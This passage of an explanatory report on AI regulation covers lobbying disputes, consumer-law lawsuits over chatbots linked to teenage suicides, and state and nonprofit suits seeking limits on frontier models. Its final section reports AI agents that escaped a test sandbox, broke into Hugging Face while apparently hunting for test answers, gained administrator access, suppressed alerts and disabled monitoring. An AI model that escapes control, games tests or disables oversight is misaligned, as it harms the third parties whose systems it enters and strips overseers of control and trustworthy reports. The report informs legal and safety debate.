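His first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Bengio was never part of a leading AI company. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he gave up a claim to shares that may have been worth $2 million rather than promise not to criticise the company.

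Alexander also shows that Amodei held these views before he had a company to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and others for a conversation about strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped companies would cooperate. An adviser he hired proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. According to the adviser, Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

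Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events partly support him. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale in September, citing "everything happening with [AI] safety", which does not fit well with a scheme to raise the share price. But Anthropic sold shares in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever, so the warnings did not frighten investors much.

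Alexander is more convincing about motive, at least in Amodei's case. Amodei was already worried about AI in 2013, too early for that worry to be a pretext for a share sale in 2026. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer it, but the resignations are hard to explain as marketing. Alexander's case is much weaker for Musk and Altman, whose records on regulation are less consistent. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its president paid for the main campaign against state rules.

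But a policy can protect incumbents even if its supporters are sincere. Someone who believes that his company is the most careful will easily conclude that the world is safer if its rivals move more slowly. Alexander's reply does not weaken Petti's criticism, which concerns what the rules would do and assumes that the people proposing them mean well.

The companies' lobbying is a better test than their feelings of whether warnings of catastrophe were a joint plan to capture regulators. If they were, the leading firms should have asked for strict laws, but Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, the strictest bill on offer. Anthropic fits the accusation best, since it backed SB 53 and funded supporters of regulation. But SB 53's main duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and spare most start-ups. A firm trying to shut out small competitors would have wanted rules that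 burdened them.

The critics have a stronger case on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on them, and Nvidia organised an open letter in their defence. Masnick, the editor of the technology site Techdirt, reports that OpenAI and Google signed it after a few days of criticism, and that Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban. Masnick replied that the company merely wanted to ban everything that made open models good. Whatever Amodei believes, such limits would restrict the cheap Chinese rivals McNamee had in mind, and they could also stop people from removing a model's safeguards against helping to build weapons.

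## Lawsuits that use consumer law against AI developers

While legislators debated new AI laws, families, nonprofits and state attorneys general were suing AI companies under much older consumer laws. The early suits concerned chatbots that allegedly harmed their users. By the autumn of 2026, plaintiffs were citing the same laws to ask judges to stop companies from building more capable models. General consumer law is harder to preempt because most federal proposals target state rules written for AI. Even the ten-year ban on state AI rules that the Senate rejected in 2025 would largely have spared laws that apply to every business.

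### What a plaintiff has to prove

In June 2026 Michael Lines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. The title page of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists seven claims, nearly all versions of the first three tools in this table. The November suits added the fourth tool.

| Legal tool | What the plaintiff must show | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defect in a product's design or warnings caused an injury, however careful the maker was | Damages |
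| Negligence | The company owed people a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused an injury | Damages |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice; private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property because of it | An end to the practice and the return of money; penalties only if a public prosecutor sues |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right that many people share | An end to the hazard |

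Strict liability helps families most, because they don't have to prove what a company's engineers knew or how careful they were. But it applies only to products, and American courts have usually not treated words and ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its mushroom encyclopaedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. An AI company can argue that a chatbot's answers are like the text of the encyclopaedia, and so are not products.

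Lines also brought a claim of negligent undertaking. This claim covers someone who volunteers to protect others and does it carelessly, such as a company that advertises a safeguard that fails.

### Chatbots and teenagers

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first widely reported case in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14, after months of chatting with characters on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented personalities. Garcia alleged that the chatbots had posed as a lover and as a licensed therapist and had drawn him into sexual conversations. According to her complaint, the company had failed to keep children away from such material or alert parents to signs of danger. She also sued Google, which had hired the app's founders.

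Character.AI replied that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. She allowed the product claims where they concerned the design of the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Later plaintiffs could use that distinction to argue that the mushroom case did not apply to them.

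In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms, before any jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Conway's ruling is a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

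The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his suicide. He had first used ChatGPT, a general assistant, for schoolwork. His parents alleged that it became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and discussed methods with him. They also alleged that OpenAI cut its safety tests short to release the model sooner, and that its systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. The same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

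In court OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Those warnings don't fully answer his parents' complaint about what the chatbot wrote in between. But causation is hard to prove in any such case, because a jury has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life.

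California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was fairly friendly towards OpenAI at that point. After meeting Altman, he thought the company was working quickly to make ChatGPT safer for children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a dozen suits that Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, had helped file in California before October 2026, and four more in the middle of that month. The state's courts have grouped many of them into one coordinated proceeding. On 13 October a mother also filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of her two children's data. Of these cases, hers is the closest to the data leaks that people often mean by "AI safety".

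Some lawsuits concern harm that a ChatGPT user did to someone else. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes one by a Californian woman who alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, and another over a murder-suicide. OpenAI responded that it had kept improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress and calm a conversation, with advice from mental health clinicians. Those improvements are a reason to expect fewer such cases, but they have little bearing on whether earlier versions were defective.

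Since January 2026, California families have also been able to sue companion chatbot operators under SB 243, though most of the claims above do not depend on that law.

### From false promises to future models

State officials have concentrated on what OpenAI told its customers. Florida sued the company and Altman in June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair practices. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate suits that share long identical passages.

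Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, bad tax advice and the collection of children's data. They also cite the "12+" age rating OpenAI claimed for its app and its pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say it never fulfilled. Consumer lawyers are used to handling false safety claims by comparing the advertisement with the evidence and asking whether a reasonable customer would have been misled.

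Some of the remedies go much further. In September Uthmeier asked the judge to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. Judges normally fit an order to the wrong the plaintiff has proved, but a parent who thought ChatGPT was safe for a 13-year-old has a complaint about an existing product. Iowa has the most direct link between the wrong it alleges and the order it wants, because it brought a separate claim over OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

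Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. After Uthmeier made the request, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. He added that it wanted rules for the entire industry and "not just one company".

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, seeking an industry-wide order: Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, had also sued OpenAI in March on behalf of a woman who blamed ChatGPT for a severe mental illness (Redmond (2026), *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over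 ChatGPT mental harms*). A consumer group and a child-safety group have thus joined campaigners on advanced AI in one lawsuit without having to agree on what "AI safety" means.

Platkin did not need a victim like Sewell Setzer, because his clients want an order and no damages. They rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which in effect obliges a business not to operate in ways that are unlawful or unfair. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they name five unlawful practices:

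- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

They add that all this amounts to a public nuisance.

The lawsuits allege both past and future harms. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Platkin opens with the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and adds four smaller incidents: an attempt to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around vote counts in Georgia. He then cites the developers'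 own predictions. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic warned investors in a share sale document that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits want a judge to bar the five companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best as of 12 November 2026, and from using AI systems to run research into more capable AI. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the nonprofits' evidence of safety failures substantial but thinks this order will be much harder to win.

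The companies' own statements are the strongest part of the case. Plaintiffs usually struggle to prove that a manufacturer knew of a danger, but here the chief executives publicly acknowledged it. The law also allows a judge to stop a business that "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, so a court can act before any harm occurs.

But a forecast is not an admission that a company is breaking the law today. A one-in-four chance of disaster means that disaster probably won't happen, and companies can say they give these warnings to explain why they take precautions. All the incidents in the nonprofits' opening paragraph involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX seems to depend more on future harm. Hetzscholdt also objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Aircraft can be controlled even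 though engineers can't predict everything they will do.

The companies will probably attack the nonprofits' standing, meaning their right to bring the case. In 2004, California voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property through the practice they complain about. The nonprofits' answer, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, is that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. They have a good precedent in a 2023 case, in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened its mission. The nonprofits still have to show that they diverted resources because of what these five companies did, and did not spend them on the lawsuit or on campaigning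 they would have done anyway.

If they get past that, it is unclear what a judge could sensibly order. Somebody would have to decide whether a new model is "more capable" than an old one that is better at some tasks and worse at others. The order would not bind developers elsewhere, including in China. California judges can also decline to act under this law when a case would make them set complicated economic policy that belongs to legislators, such as whether to halt an industry. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers were already doubtful about suits to prevent an AI catastrophe.

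AI users in California and Florida have meanwhile brought the opposite complaint. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. If both suits succeeded, the companies would be liable for this agreement as well as for failing to stop. Antitrust law also protects consumers, in this case from paying more for worse products.

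Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other defendants did not immediately respond. By 13 November no court had ruled on any part of it.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Bonta sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did. His office had opened an investigation after the July break-in and subpoenaed documents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

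Both sides agree on the outline of what happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says about 700 agents carried out the attack over two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

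In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight that it did not provide, which would be a fraudulent practice under the Unfair Competition Law. He also says its tests endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer, which would be a public nuisance.

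Bonta mocks "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed the protections built into its public models and tested the rest in an environment with known flaws. He describes a company that handled dangerous equipment carelessly, and the machines' intentions hardly matter to his argument. Yet a few paragraphs later he quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He uses the catastrophic sense of "AI safety" to explain why the case is urgent, but relies on the consumer sense to argue that OpenAI's conduct was illegal.

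Most of the harm he alleges has already happened. Besides Hugging Face, he cites attacks on other databases and websites, and an incident in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had told the public about 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. He also accuses it of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

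Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the hazard, return money it obtained improperly and give up the profits. He has not asked for a general freeze. He also wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a judge counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But a judge could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted each of many thousands of communications as a separate violation.

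In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports the company's response. Pusateri said that Bonta appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. Sharing the problem with other companies is not much of a legal defence, but if OpenAI has already fixed its test environments, it can argue that a judge has no hazard left to remove. Bonta replies that in early October the company reported agents that had suppressed alerts and disabled its monitoring.

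This case avoids most of the nonprofits' difficulties. An attorney general can sue without having lost money or property. The First Amendment argument that Character.AI tried would hardly help OpenAI, since breaking into a computer isn't speech, and no user's decision came between the company's tests and the damage. California courts have also been willing to apply public nuisance law broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous.

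The deception claim is less certain. OpenAI can argue that its safety statements described its aims, or that ordinary ChatGPT customers paid no attention to how it tested unreleased models. Hugging Face is a company with its own lawyers, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its services, so Bonta may find it hard to identify consumers who are owed money. For the nuisance claim, he must show a substantial and continuing danger to the public, and OpenAI will presumably answer that five datasets at one company are not a public emergency.

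The title page of Bonta's complaint does not mention SB 53, California's law on frontier models. He could still use SB 53, because a practice that breaks another statute counts as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But the break-in fell far short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The older Unfair Competition Law lets him act on a much smaller harm if he can prove that a business practice caused it.
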